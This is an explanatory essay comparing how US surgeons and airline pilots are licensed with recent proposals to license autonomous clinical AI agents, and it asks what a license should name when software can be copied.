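# Licensing AI agents like surgeons and pilots

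## How surgeons and pilots are licensed

Under occupational licensing, a government allows only people it has approved to carry out an activity. The United States licenses physicians, lawyers, pilots and many other occupations. Several proposals would extend licensing to AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal with little or no human review of each step. Such an agent might diagnose a patient, renew a prescription or drive a car. Surgeons and airline pilots face some of the most thorough controls of any occupation, but the controls for each focus on quite different things.

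### Why governments license

A license is legal permission that a person must have before doing something, and that the issuing authority can take away. The usual argument for requiring one is that clients cannot judge competence themselves. A patient who needs a gallbladder out cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one by talking to them. Often the patient cannot tell afterwards either, since people sometimes do badly under good surgeons and recover under poor ones. An airline passenger never meets the pilot. In most markets a customer who chose badly can go elsewhere next time, but a patient or passenger may not survive a botched operation or a crash. So the state checks surgeons and pilots in advance. *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), describes the aim as ensuring that all practicing physicians have appropriate education and training and keep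 to recognized standards of conduct.

Each license has a scope of practice, the set of acts it covers, which legislatures and licensing agencies define. Besides client protection, LSU Law Center's *Licensure Issues* points to a strong element of trade regulation here, because each licensed group tries to widen its own scope, usually at other groups' expense. In its example, a state reserves acupuncture for physicians, so traditional practitioners can work only in association with a physician, patients pay more, and physicians supervise a practice they know nothing about. Economists also dispute how far licensing raises quality.

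### The surgeon

Someone who wants to be a general surgeon in Alabama goes to medical school after college, normally for four years, and starts taking the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) while there. The FSMB runs this examination jointly with NBME, a testing organization, according to the USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025). It has three parts, called Steps. According to Wikipedia's article *United States Medical Licensing Examination*, Step 1 tests the basic sciences behind medicine, Step 2 the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 the knowledge needed to treat them without it. Candidates take Step 3 after they have started work in a hospital.

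That hospital work is residency, a period of paid practice under supervision. The American Board of Surgery, a private nonprofit that examines surgeons, lists its requirements in its *Booklet of Information* (2025). A resident must complete at least five years, with 48 weeks of full-time clinical work in each, at no more than three hospital programs, and must spend the last two years in the same program. The resident must perform at least 850 operations as surgeon, including at least 200 during the final stage, as chief resident. A chief resident has ultimate clinical responsibility for patients, though teaching staff still supervise. The resident must also complete at least 250 operations before the third year begins, which can include operations as first assistant, and must guide a colleague through at least 25 cases as teaching assistant.

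A resident needs more than a sufficient number of operations. The program director, who has watched the resident work for a long time, must attest that the resident has sufficient knowledge, clinical judgment, technical skill and ethical standing. The board will not admit anyone who lacks experience of major operations and independent decisions at the end of training, however many years they have trained.

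In Alabama, a surgeon can hold a state license years before finishing surgical training. FSMB's *State-Specific Requirements For Initial Medical Licensure* lists the state's requirement as one year of accredited residency for graduates of American medical schools and three for foreign graduates. Alaska requires two and three years, respectively. State boards look at medical education, residency, examination results and what the FSMB calls "mental, moral, and physical fitness to safely practice medicine".

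The license is also much broader than most patients would guess. The license itself would allow a dermatologist to take out an appendix, because it covers what PracticeLink's *You've got the degree and the training. How about the license?*, a trade-magazine guide for physicians, calls general, undifferentiated practice.

Hospitals are the main safeguard against this. Before a hospital lets a surgeon work there, it checks the surgeon's licenses, training and record, a process called credentialing. It need not take the surgeon's word for these. *Pathway to Licensure* outlines an FSMB service that verifies a physician's education, residency, examination history, disciplinary history and board certification at the original source. The service keeps the results for life and will send them to nearly any hospital or state board at the physician's request. The hospital then grants privileges, which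 are the specific procedures it allows that surgeon to perform. A new surgeon might get privileges for hernia repair and gallbladder removal but have to wait for anything involving the esophagus. Hospitals review each surgeon's appointment and privileges periodically, commonly every two or three years, and can narrow or end them.

Surgeons can also be board certified. Certification is a formal statement by an examiner that a person or system met a standard. The law can require certification, but it does not for surgeons. After residency, a surgeon takes the American Board of Surgery's written examination and then an oral one. Since the 2025–2026 academic year, candidates have needed a full state license to register for the oral. They get up to four attempts at the written examination and three at the oral, all within seven years of finishing residency. The board regards the process as voluntary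 and says its purpose is "not to designate who shall or shall not perform surgical operations". It warns that a certificate does not imply competence in the full range of complex procedures in general surgery. It believes local bodies should decide which procedures each surgeon may perform, based on the surgeon's training, depth of experience, patient outcomes compared with those of peers, and certification status.

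Although certification is called voluntary, many hospitals expect it. The board, in turn, expects applicants to hold admitting privileges at an accredited institution unless they are still in further training or on active military duty. No single body has a complete picture of a surgeon, and each relies partly on the others' checks.

Once licensed, a surgeon doesn't have to prove a great deal to keep the license. The FSMB reports that physicians in most states renew it every one or two years by showing acceptable standards of ethics and practice and, in nearly all states, attendance at continuing medical education. California, for example, requires 50 hours of it in each two-year cycle, according to Ross University School of Medicine's *Professional Licensure Disclosure*. Renewal does not normally involve another examination.

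Certification is stricter. The American Board of Surgery requires surgeons to pass an online assessment every other year, starting two years after they first certify, and gives them two weeks to finish it (*Stay Board Certified*). Surgeons must also earn 125 credits of continuing education every five years (*Stay Certified*) and participate in a registry of patient outcomes or a quality program (*Continuous Certification Program Summary*). The board may send someone to observe a surgeon's clinical performance before renewing a certificate, but the routine check is a test of knowledge, so a surgeon can renew throughout a career without an examiner ever watching them operate.

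### The pilot

Airline pilots answer to one national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and many of its requirements involve having a qualified person watch them fly.

The "certificate" that the FAA issues to pilots is a license in the sense given above, because it is illegal to fly without the right one and the FAA can suspend or revoke it. Despite the shared name, it has little in common with a surgeon's board certificate, which is voluntary.

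Part 61 of the federal aviation regulations contains the rules for individual pilots. A beginner typically starts with a private pilot certificate, which takes at least 40 hours of flight time, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. A commercial certificate then lets the pilot fly for pay, within limits. For instance, an airplane pilot who has not also qualified to fly by instruments may not carry paying passengers at night or on cross-country flights of more than 50 nautical miles.

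Both pilots on an airline flight need the highest grade of license, the airline transport pilot certificate. Applicants must normally be at least 23 and have 1,500 hours of flight time, including 500 cross-country, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. Up to 100 of the 1,500 hours can be in a simulator. From age 21, current and former military pilots can apply with 750 hours, graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation with 1,000 and those with an associate's degree in aviation with 1,250. They get a restricted certificate and cannot serve as airline captains until the restriction is removed. Before the written test, applicants for multiengine airplanes complete a course with at least 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in a simulator, where they practice stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes and flying through ice and thunderstorms. Applicants take a practical test with an examiner after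 the written test.

Besides a certificate, a pilot needs a type rating to fly a large aircraft or any jet. This is a separate qualification for one type of aircraft, with its own training and practical test. A captain who has spent ten years on the Boeing 737 needs a new rating to fly an Airbus A320. Type ratings are aviation's closest equivalent to a surgeon's privileges, but the regulator grants them for a type of aircraft, while a hospital grants privileges for particular procedures.

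The pilot also needs a medical certificate. A captain's lasts 12 months, or six once the captain has turned 40.

Supervision then starts again at the airline. The airline rules in the eCFR require a pilot newly trained on jets to first fly at least 25 hours on scheduled flights under a check pilot. The FAA describes check pilots in *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) as airmen it has approved to evaluate other pilots. They make sure that a pilot is competent in a particular aircraft before leaving training and stays competent afterwards. Many work for the same airline as the pilots they check. An FAA inspector must also observe a new captain on at least one flight, including the takeoff and landing.

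The restrictions loosen gradually after that. A new first officer (the second in command) must log 100 hours on the aircraft type within 120 days. Until the first officer reaches 100 hours, the captain must make every takeoff and landing in difficult conditions, such as a crosswind above 15 knots, slush on the runway or reported windshear, unless the captain is a check pilot. At least one of the two pilots must normally have 75 hours on the type. Promotion to captain requires a further 1,000 hours, mostly as an airline first officer. The FAA introduced this requirement in *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013).

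From then on the captain faces a series of recurrent checks, meaning repeated tests or reviews that a license holder must pass to go on practicing, along with rules on recent flying:

| What an airline captain must have done | Within the last |
|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type, or in an approved simulator | 90 days |
| A proficiency check or an approved simulator course | 6 months |
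| A proficiency check in the aircraft type | 12 months |
| A line check, in which a check pilot observes an ordinary flight | 12 months |
| A medical examination | 12 months, or 6 from age 40 |

The proficiency check usually takes place in a simulator and includes emergencies such as an engine failure. A pilot who gets a maneuver wrong may receive extra training on the spot and try again. A pilot who still fails cannot fly for the airline until he or she passes. First officers take similar checks less often.

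A pilot certificate stays valid until the pilot surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, but the pilot's right to use it on an airline flight can lapse in as little as three months. A surgeon's medical license, by contrast, expires every year or two, but the surgeon can renew it without demonstrating any surgery.

### Three approvals in aviation

Besides licensing the pilot, the FAA separately approves two other things before an airliner carries passengers.

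Aircraft are certified separately from pilots. In the contents list of the eCFR's *Title 14, Chapter I* (2026), they come under Part 21, "Certification Procedures for Products and Articles". A manufacturer has to show that a design meets safety standards, and once the FAA approves the design, the manufacturer can build many aircraft to it.

The other is the airline, which needs its own certificate to operate and must get FAA approval for its training program. The FAA treats individual pilots' results as evidence about the company. Under a provision in the eCFR, trainees who progress well and pass their flight check can skip some scheduled training hours. If the FAA finds that 20 percent of those checks at a training base failed over six months, the airline can no longer let trainees there skip hours until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

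Responsibility is divided in a similar way. Under the eCFR, the airline is responsible for operational control of its flights, while the captain is in command during the flight and answers for the safety of everyone on board. A rudder that jams because of a design fault is a matter for the manufacturer, while landing too fast in a crosswind is a matter for the captain and perhaps also for the airline that trained and scheduled the captain. Medicine has a looser version of this arrangement, with separate authorities for medical devices, doctors and hospitals.

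The arrangement works because an aircraft and a pilot are plainly different things. Engineers design the aircraft, and the pilot exercises judgment about what to do with it on a given day. An AI agent is both at once. A company designs it, tests it and ships it as a manufacturer does an aircraft, and the agent then decides what to do in a particular case, as the pilot does. (The hospital or company that puts the agent to work would still be separate, in roughly the airline's position.)

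### The parts of an AI agent

"The AI" can refer to several things, and a regulator would need to know which one it was approving. Suppose a company offers an agent that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. The company probably built the agent on a base model that someone else trained. A base model is a trained AI model on which one or more products are built, so another firm might be using the same one to book business travel.

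The company then gives the base model written instructions about which drugs the agent may renew and at what doses, access to pharmacy records, and a tool for sending prescriptions. It also installs a safeguard that passes any patient who mentions chest pain to a doctor. The deployed system is the base model together with its instructions, tools, data access and safeguards. If 400 patients request a renewal at the same moment, 400 copies of that system run at once, and each running copy is an instance.

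If the company rewrites the instructions on Tuesday to allow a higher dose, the base model stays the same, but the deployed system changes, and so does every instance started afterward. If the company later switches to a newer base model but keeps the same instructions, the deployed system changes again, while the travel agent that runs on the old base model is unaffected.

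## The proposals to license AI and the argument behind them

In the United States, health AI that needs approval goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats it as a kind of medical device. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that some of it should go through something closer to the licensing of new doctors, but their proposals differ considerably. Two teams of academics want exams, a supervised trial and a new federal regulator. A think tank has written a bill that would have states license companies, partly so that they don't have to wait for the FDA. The country's main doctors' association also uses the word "licensure", but does not mean a license to practice medicine.

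### A federal license for the AI system

Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra made the case for licensing AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a November 2025 article in JAMA Internal Medicine. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they argue that device review works best for a tool that one manufacturer makes for one narrow task, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions. But generative AI can do many tasks, and several companies may contribute to it. One may build the base model, another may adapt it and a third may supply plug-ins, so it is unclear which of them answers to the regulator.

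The scheme closely follows a physician's career. An AI system would first take "AI national board examinations" covering defined competencies. It would then do a "residency", a supervised pilot at one of several accredited health systems. Its license would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and would include guidance on how clinicians should oversee each function. A hospital's AI committee would choose which of those functions to allow there, as hospitals do when they grant a surgeon privileges, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a threshold. Every year the system would have to take an updated set of tests, and a board would review how it had performed with patients.

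"Digital boards" would handle complaints. They could put an AI system on probation, order a software patch or an extra safeguard, or suspend or revoke its license. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models, a counterpart to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records actions against clinicians.

The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while an AI's license was restricted, and for riskier functions. Liability would shift to the developer where the system worked more independently, for example on lower-risk functions. Oddly, this might make developers liable mostly for the mistakes that do the least damage.

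The authors are less definite about who would run the licensing system. They would prefer a new federal licensing board, but they also describe a version that relies on existing bodies. In that version, the FDA would assess systems before they reach the market, so that developers need not apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle discipline under some federal coordination.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in JAMA in April 2026 and gave it a more exact entry standard. They discuss autonomous clinical AI, which makes decisions about patients' care without a clinician reviewing each case, and they start from the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argued that AI which helps doctors work faster can only get more work out of existing doctors, and may burn them out. In his view, only AI that handles some care by itself adds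 capacity. This is a reason to let AI practice alone, but not obviously a reason to license it. A legislator worried enough about the shortage might just as easily conclude that the controls should be looser.

Bergman's example is a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. Before an AI system could work there, it would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three Steps of the USMLE and on any relevant board examinations. This is a higher bar than doctors face, because they only have to pass. On each Step, about half of recent human test-takers would not meet the standard for AI.

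The system would then see a set number of patients at the center while human clinicians reviewed its cases. A center with no physicians left would presumably need reviewers from elsewhere. If the system did well, it would get a license for a defined scope in that setting. For instance, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It could handle some routine cases on its own and would pass anything serious or outside its scope to a human. The license would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

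Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to run the licensing system, and developers' fees would pay for it. The office would set its benchmarks with help from specialty boards and the bodies that accredit residencies and hospitals. Its decisions on competence would bind the states, which would focus on matters such as scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

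Bergman also objects to reviews that look only at the base model, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The hospital or clinic that deploys the system would therefore carry significant responsibility, including for testing it on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results locally.

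### A state license for the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale founded, has written the most detailed proposal for what a license would involve, a model bill that legislators in any state can introduce. Like Bergman, the institute cites rural shortages, but it is much more concerned with speed. Its January memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), promises investors legal certainty and a way for startups to deploy highly autonomous AI "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances".

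The Cicero Institute published the first version that month as its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026). Legislators introduced early versions in Idaho and Iowa during 2026, but neither state passed one, according to the physician Azra Bihorac's Nonalgorithmic essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The institute published version 2.0 in August and version 2.1 in September. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, posted a nearly identical bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a member's draft for its task forces to debate and vote on.

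The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (version 2.0, 2026) would create a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which would be a company or other legal entity. The head of the state's occupational licensing division would license these providers, with advice from a new board.

Each license has an autonomy level and a class, which indicates the legal basis for the service. Class A covers services that the state regulates as professional care and that do not rely on FDA clearance. Class B covers AI that has FDA clearance for the use in question, and a company with that clearance qualifies automatically. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis.

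The autonomy levels run from L0 to L3:

- L0 is for AI that needs no license but whose operator gets one anyway, for example so that insurers will pay for it directly.
- L1 is for AI that gives advice on critical or time-sensitive conditions, where people rely on it in place of their own judgment.
- L2 is for AI that carries out clinical actions under the supervision of a licensed human who can intervene.
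- L3 is for AI that can diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without a human supervising each case.

Whether a company needs a license also depends on the patient's condition. AI that suggests ways to manage diabetes is exempt, while AI that guides the treatment of a suspected stroke may need L1. Fully autonomous AI always needs L3, even for preventive care. At L2 and L3, the AI could order tests and prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

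L2 would seem to include both an AI that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve one by one and an AI that sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, where a doctor can step in if something looks wrong. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) put the first at A2 ("human-confirmed execution") and the second at A3 ("bounded delegated action") on a five-level scale, and they treat the line between the two as the point at which people delegate clinical authority to the machine. The Cicero act doesn't distinguish between them, so a company could move from one arrangement to the other without changing its level. Liu and Liu also classify each task within a particular workflow, not a whole company or product, and they hold that A1 (advice only) or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks indefinitely.

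#### Getting the license and keeping it

A company applying for a license must have malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for winding down its service. For L2 or L3, it must also have a physician as medical director. The act leaves the licensing division to publish benchmarks instead of specifying an examination. The benchmarks should require the AI to do at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in a similar specialty.

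The division has 30 days to say whether an application is complete, and if it doesn't respond, the application is treated as complete. It then has 90 days to decide, or 120 if the applicant's data collection needs a research ethics review. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license once its representative swears that it meets the requirements. That license lasts for 90 days or until the division decides, whichever comes first. An understaffed division could therefore let an autonomous AI treat patients based on the company's own statement. In the Penn LDI interview, Bressman urged states that experiment with licensing to set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms".

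A new company normally receives a two-year provisional license. This puts it in a regulatory sandbox, where the state relaxes some rules for a supervised trial. The division can limit where the service operates, how many patients it takes and which conditions it treats, and can require physicians to review a certain number of cases first.

However, the company may treat any consenting patient, regardless of the caps on location or patient numbers, if a physician has referred them and they meet one of six criteria. These include living in a federally designated shortage area, having several chronic conditions, and being unable to see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. I expect this exception to cover a good share of the people who want such a service.

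 The limits on conditions and the physician reviews would still apply.

The company gets a full license after two years if its AI has met the benchmarks, though it can apply to leave the provisional stage early. Once fully licensed, it must file annual performance reports. The division may suspend the license if those reports show that safety has worsened or that the model has "drifted" (its performance has changed over time).

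The company must also keep an unalterable record of every version of its AI for two years, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its written instructions. Auditors could then replay the AI's reasoning in a patient's case. But the requirement exempts components that the company cannot access, "such as general purpose large language models". The blood-pressure agent described earlier runs on another firm's base model, so the record would contain the agent's instructions but not the base model's weights, which largely determine its decisions. If the other firm retired that model, auditors might be unable to replay the agent's reasoning.

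#### Voting rules and liability

A two-thirds rule protects licensed companies from new restrictions. The governor appoints the advisory board's nine members and can remove them at will. Four are clinicians, one represents the public and four have expertise in areas such as health technology, AI or patient safety. Any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or makes it materially harder to enter the market, needs six votes. The division must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. None of these requirements would apply to a rule that gave AI more freedom. The division could still discipline an individual company without a board vote.

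The institute presents this as a defense against doctors who want to protect their incomes, a reasonable worry given how licensed groups have fought over scope of practice. Nonalgorithmic replies that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance provisions plainly serve AI companies' economic interests.

If the AI harms a patient, the patient can sue the company, which owes the same kind of professional duty as a human provider. During the provisional stage, the act caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. The medical director does not become liable for the AI's decisions merely by holding the post.

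The three schemes compare as follows:

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the license | An AI system, for listed functions | An AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | A company that operates clinical AI |
| Who grants it | Ideally a new federal board | A federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | A state licensing division |
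| What comes first | AI board examinations and a supervised pilot | Median USMLE scores, relevant board examinations and supervised deployment | Insurance, a bond and state benchmarks, then a provisional license |
| How long it lasts | Subject to annual retesting | One or two years | Two years provisionally, then a full license with annual reports |
| Who answers for harm | Clinician and institution, then the developer as autonomy grows | The deploying institution carries much of the responsibility | The company, with a cap on some damages at first |

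### What the medical associations accept

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea of AI as a new kind of doctor in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. A resolution proposed within the AMA would have the association draft legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

Even so, the AMA's governance framework of October 2026 has much in common with the academic proposals. Its principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that it contains four questions about which tasks an AI agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable. The framework also refers to licensure, which a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate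 in a defined clinical capacity", not permission to practice medicine. A separate AMA brief covers liability.

The AMA would authorize an AI system to do a job, while the Cicero act would make the company behind it a provider. The difference is partly about status, but it also has practical effects. An authorization to renew blood-pressure prescriptions would cover only those renewals. A Cicero license has limits too, but within them the act presumes that AI services are allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk supported by data.

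The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state boards that license doctors, has taken some steps in this direction. According to TechTarget, its 2024 report acknowledged that the boards cannot regulate AI directly and can only regulate the clinicians who use it. But JD Supra noted that the report also recommended that boards review how their states define the practice of medicine, to ensure oversight of those who provide care, "human or otherwise". In May 2026 the federation set up a group to write recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

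By December the federation was calling for physician-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the recommendations could have major implications for companies if state boards adopt them. The federation cannot impose them itself because it does not issue licenses.

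### The shared argument

The advocates of licensing differ on who should hold the license and how hard it should be to get, but they rely on much the same argument:

1. AI agents exercise open-ended judgment, which a single product review cannot cover.
2. Professional licensing controls that kind of judgment in people.
3. What makes licensing work in people also holds for software.

If all of this is true, there is a good case for licensing AI agents.

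Two products illustrate the claim about open-ended judgment. An examiner can review software that classifies lung lesions by collecting scans with known diagnoses and counting the errors. An agent in primary care has to deal with whoever turns up. A patient might come in about a sore knee and mention in passing that he has stopped taking his blood thinner, and no set of test cases will contain every such combination. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel make a similar point in the passage that appears in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), calling existing frameworks "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems".

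This argument is persuasive for a general-purpose agent but less so for a narrow one. An agent that only renews prescriptions from a fixed list, as in one of Utah's pilots, is closer to the lung software. Product regulation can also involve more than one review. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute's own summary of its act of the same name, compares the annual reports the act would require to the FDA's "total product life cycle" approach, which follows a device after it reaches the market.

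Bressman and colleagues compare today's worries about AI with those about medicine in the late 19th century, when patients faced quack remedies and doctors' training varied widely. AI systems can state falsehoods confidently, and their performance can drift. Licensing doctors combined entry standards with continuing oversight, and Bressman and colleagues think the same combination could work again for AI.

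It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the license, because much of the control over doctors comes from residency, hospitals, specialty boards and the courts. The academic proposals copy many of these controls, including the hospital's power to decide what the system may do on its premises. Under the Cicero act, a company could treat patients directly, without going through a hospital.

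The claim that the same controls will work on software is the most open to challenge of the three. The Cicero Institute promises in its summary that an AI that acts like a doctor will be "licensed, insured, and regulated like a doctor". But an AI could act exactly like a doctor in a consultation and still lack traits that licensing depends on, such as being limited to one place at a time. Licensing laws rarely mention these traits because, until now, every applicant had them.

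The proposals make some allowances for software, such as patches, version records and checks for drift. Some of the differences between software and people could also help regulators. For example, an examiner can give software the same case a thousand times, which isn't practical with a human candidate. So the analogy should be tested separately for each control.

### What each control assumes

Each of the familiar controls takes something for granted about the person who holds the license:

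- A license assumes that the person who qualified is the person who does the work. It also assumes that there is one of them, with a name and a limited number of hours in the day.
- An examination can cover only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know. It assumes that someone who answers the sample well, without having seen the questions beforehand, can also handle related problems that were not on the paper.
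- Supervised practice assumes that the supervisor sees enough cases, including difficult ones, to notice a weakness. It assumes too that the trainee learns from correction and will behave in much the same way once the supervisor has left the room.
- A scope of practice assumes that a practitioner can tell when a case falls outside it, and will then stop. It also relies on skills coming in fairly predictable bundles, so that training in general surgery says something about which operations a surgeon can do.
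- Credentialing and privileges depend on a track record. A hospital that looks at a surgeon's last 200 operations assumes that the same surgeon, with much the same abilities, will perform the next one.
- Recurrent checks assume that ability changes slowly. An airline captain who passes a proficiency check in March is unlikely to be a very different pilot in April.
- Suspension and revocation assume that practitioners care about losing their livelihoods and will take care to avoid it. They also assume that a regulator can remove one bad doctor while the others carry on seeing patients, and that one doctor's bad habits mostly affect that doctor's own patients. Instances of an AI system share a model, so they can all make the same error at once, which is known as a correlated failure.
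- Liability assumes that an injured patient can find someone who made the decision, or was responsible for it, and who can explain it and pay for the harm.

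## Who or what would hold the license when software can be copied

A doctor's license names one person, who took the exams, sees the patients and can lose the right to practice. It is much less clear what an AI agent's license should name. The blood-pressure agent described earlier is one company's software running on another company's model, and 400 copies might be at work at once. A regulator could license the base model, the deployed system, each individual instance, the company that operates the system, or the function the system performs. With any of these options, a patient could still be unsafe even though the license was valid.

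### Five candidates

Licensing the base model would take the least work. Fairly few companies train models good enough for medicine, so examiners could test each model thoroughly and apply the result to every product built on it. The license would certify that the model has enough medical knowledge.

But suppose two companies build renewal agents on the same licensed model, so both agents have the same exam score. One company tells its agent to refuse a renewal if the patient has had no blood-pressure reading in six months. The other earns a fee for each prescription and tells its agent to renew unless the patient complains of symptoms. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so the second agent will keep renewing a dose that stopped working a year ago.

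Licensing the deployed system would fix this, because the system includes its instructions. The license would certify that the whole system had met the standard, and the whole system is also the most natural thing for an examiner to test.

The difficulty is in deciding how many systems there are. A company might test its agent at a clinic that keeps allergies in a separate field of the patient's record, then connect it to a clinic that types them into free-text notes, which the agent never opens. Strictly speaking, the second clinic has a different deployed system, because the data access has changed. On that reading, a company that serves 300 clinics may need 300 licenses. On a looser reading it needs one, and the license covers a connection that nobody has tested. (New versions raise the same difficulty over time.)

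The single instance looks most like a doctor, because it deals with one patient and a board could discipline it alone if it gave bad advice. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that each instance has its own interaction history, tools and memory. They argue that instances of the same model may deserve different treatment because they can have different users or behave differently.

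Suppose a licensed instance tells a patient to double her dose, and the board suspends it. By then the conversation is over and the instance no longer exists. The next patient gets a new instance from the same files, with a clean record and the same tendency to double doses. Licensing instances would make more sense if each one ran for years and built up its own memory of its patients, since two of them might then behave quite differently.

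A company, at least, is a legal person that can buy insurance, pay damages and keep records. The Cicero Institute's act would give it the license. This would guarantee that somebody answers for the agent, but not that the agent is any good. A licensed company could buy an untested agent from a startup and use it to treat patients. And if the company went bankrupt and sold a good agent to an unlicensed firm, the agent would become illegal to run even though it hadn't changed. A regulator could require approval for each agent that a company runs, but then the license would no longer be for the company alone.

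Finally, a regulator could license the function. For example, it could permit AI to renew any of 30 listed blood-pressure drugs for adults who have had a recent reading. This would guarantee that someone had judged the job suitable for a machine, which is useful because some jobs may be unsuitable however good the machine is. But two agents can perform the same function, and one may keep missing drug interactions. A license that names only the function is a general rule, like a state law that lets pharmacists give flu shots, which still relies on someone having checked the pharmacist.

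The license probably has to name the company, the software and the permitted use. It might read: "Company A may run version 4.2 of its renewal agent, on base model B, to renew prescriptions for these 30 drugs for adults at these 11 clinics." Company A would be responsible for harm, the version number would limit the license to the software that was tested, and the list of drugs would set the scope. The company would have to identify each running copy in its records, but the copies would not need their own licenses.

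This is fairly close to how the FAA regulates airlines and aircraft. But an airliner also has two licensed humans in the cockpit, and many doctors think medicine should keep the equivalent.

### The view that only people can be licensed

The AMA says its November 2026 position draws a clear line between the practice of medicine and AI as a tool that supports healthcare. It says its policymaking body adopted the principle in June 2026 that AI should be "an assistive tool" and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

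Washington state may write the human-only rule into official guidance. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) describes two drafts that the Washington Medical Commission, which licenses the state's doctors, was considering in August. One is an interpretive statement that AI cannot hold a license to practice medicine. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told the commission that this was a "straightforward and natural reading of the law". The other, a policy on doctors' use of AI, would allow AI to inform care but not to diagnose, treat or prescribe independently, and the licensed human would keep the final say.

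This seems right as a reading of current law, but legislatures can change the law. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution by Tyroch (2026), cites the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a US House bill that explores allowing FDA-approved AI to prescribe drugs. Tyroch wants the AMA to draft model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

Other reasons don't depend on a statute's wording. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so an agent can't pay damages, and it has no livelihood to lose. The AMA is also concerned with competence. Under its existing policy, which Tyroch reproduces, medical decisions should generally have a "qualified human" in the loop, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Presumably a doctor who couldn't do the job alone would struggle to notice when the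 AI was doing it badly.

Having a doctor hold the license works well when the doctor checks each case, but it is much harder when an agent treats hundreds of patients at once. An agent that handles 400 prescription renewals at a time, each taking five minutes, gets through 4,800 an hour. A doctor who spends two minutes checking each one can review 30 an hour, so it would take 160 doctors to keep up. A single doctor holding the license would see fewer than 1% of the decisions made under it.

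Washington's draft policy would make doctors fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even if the tool was at fault or their employer required them to use it. The AMA strongly objects. Whyte argues that the policy would treat AI differently from every other medical product and give doctors a reason to use it as little as possible. The AMA's own policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and should carry medical liability insurance. The AMA therefore wants the doctor to keep the license while the company takes on much of the responsibility. That is a reasonable division for a tool that a doctor uses, but for an agent that works alone, it leaves the party with most of the responsibility outside the licensing system.

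A human-only rule also doesn't stop software from working without a license. In *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a set of slides giving his personal views, FSMB lawyer Brad Sherman notes that a board has authority over the practitioner, but whether it has authority over the tool depends on the statute. Utah's AI office made an agreement authorizing an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. The medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the agreement, and the state declined. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asks whether AI of this kind is moving into the unauthorized practice of medicine. If only humans can hold a license, the answer might well be yes, unless the state has created another form of permission, as Utah did.

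Supporters of company licenses can point out that states already license hospitals and pharmacies without treating a hospital as a doctor. But a hospital license allows an organization to run a place where licensed people practice, and those people still need their own licenses. The company behind an autonomous agent would be asking for permission to provide the care itself, with no licensed person making the decision.

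The AMA would also object on grounds that have little to do with AI. In June 2026 it adopted a policy against corporate control of medicine, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The policy affirms physicians' ownership, governance and independent judgment, and opposes certain corporate ownership structures and contracts. A company that decides what its agent may prescribe, and profits from each prescription, is a fairly clear example of what the AMA is worried about.

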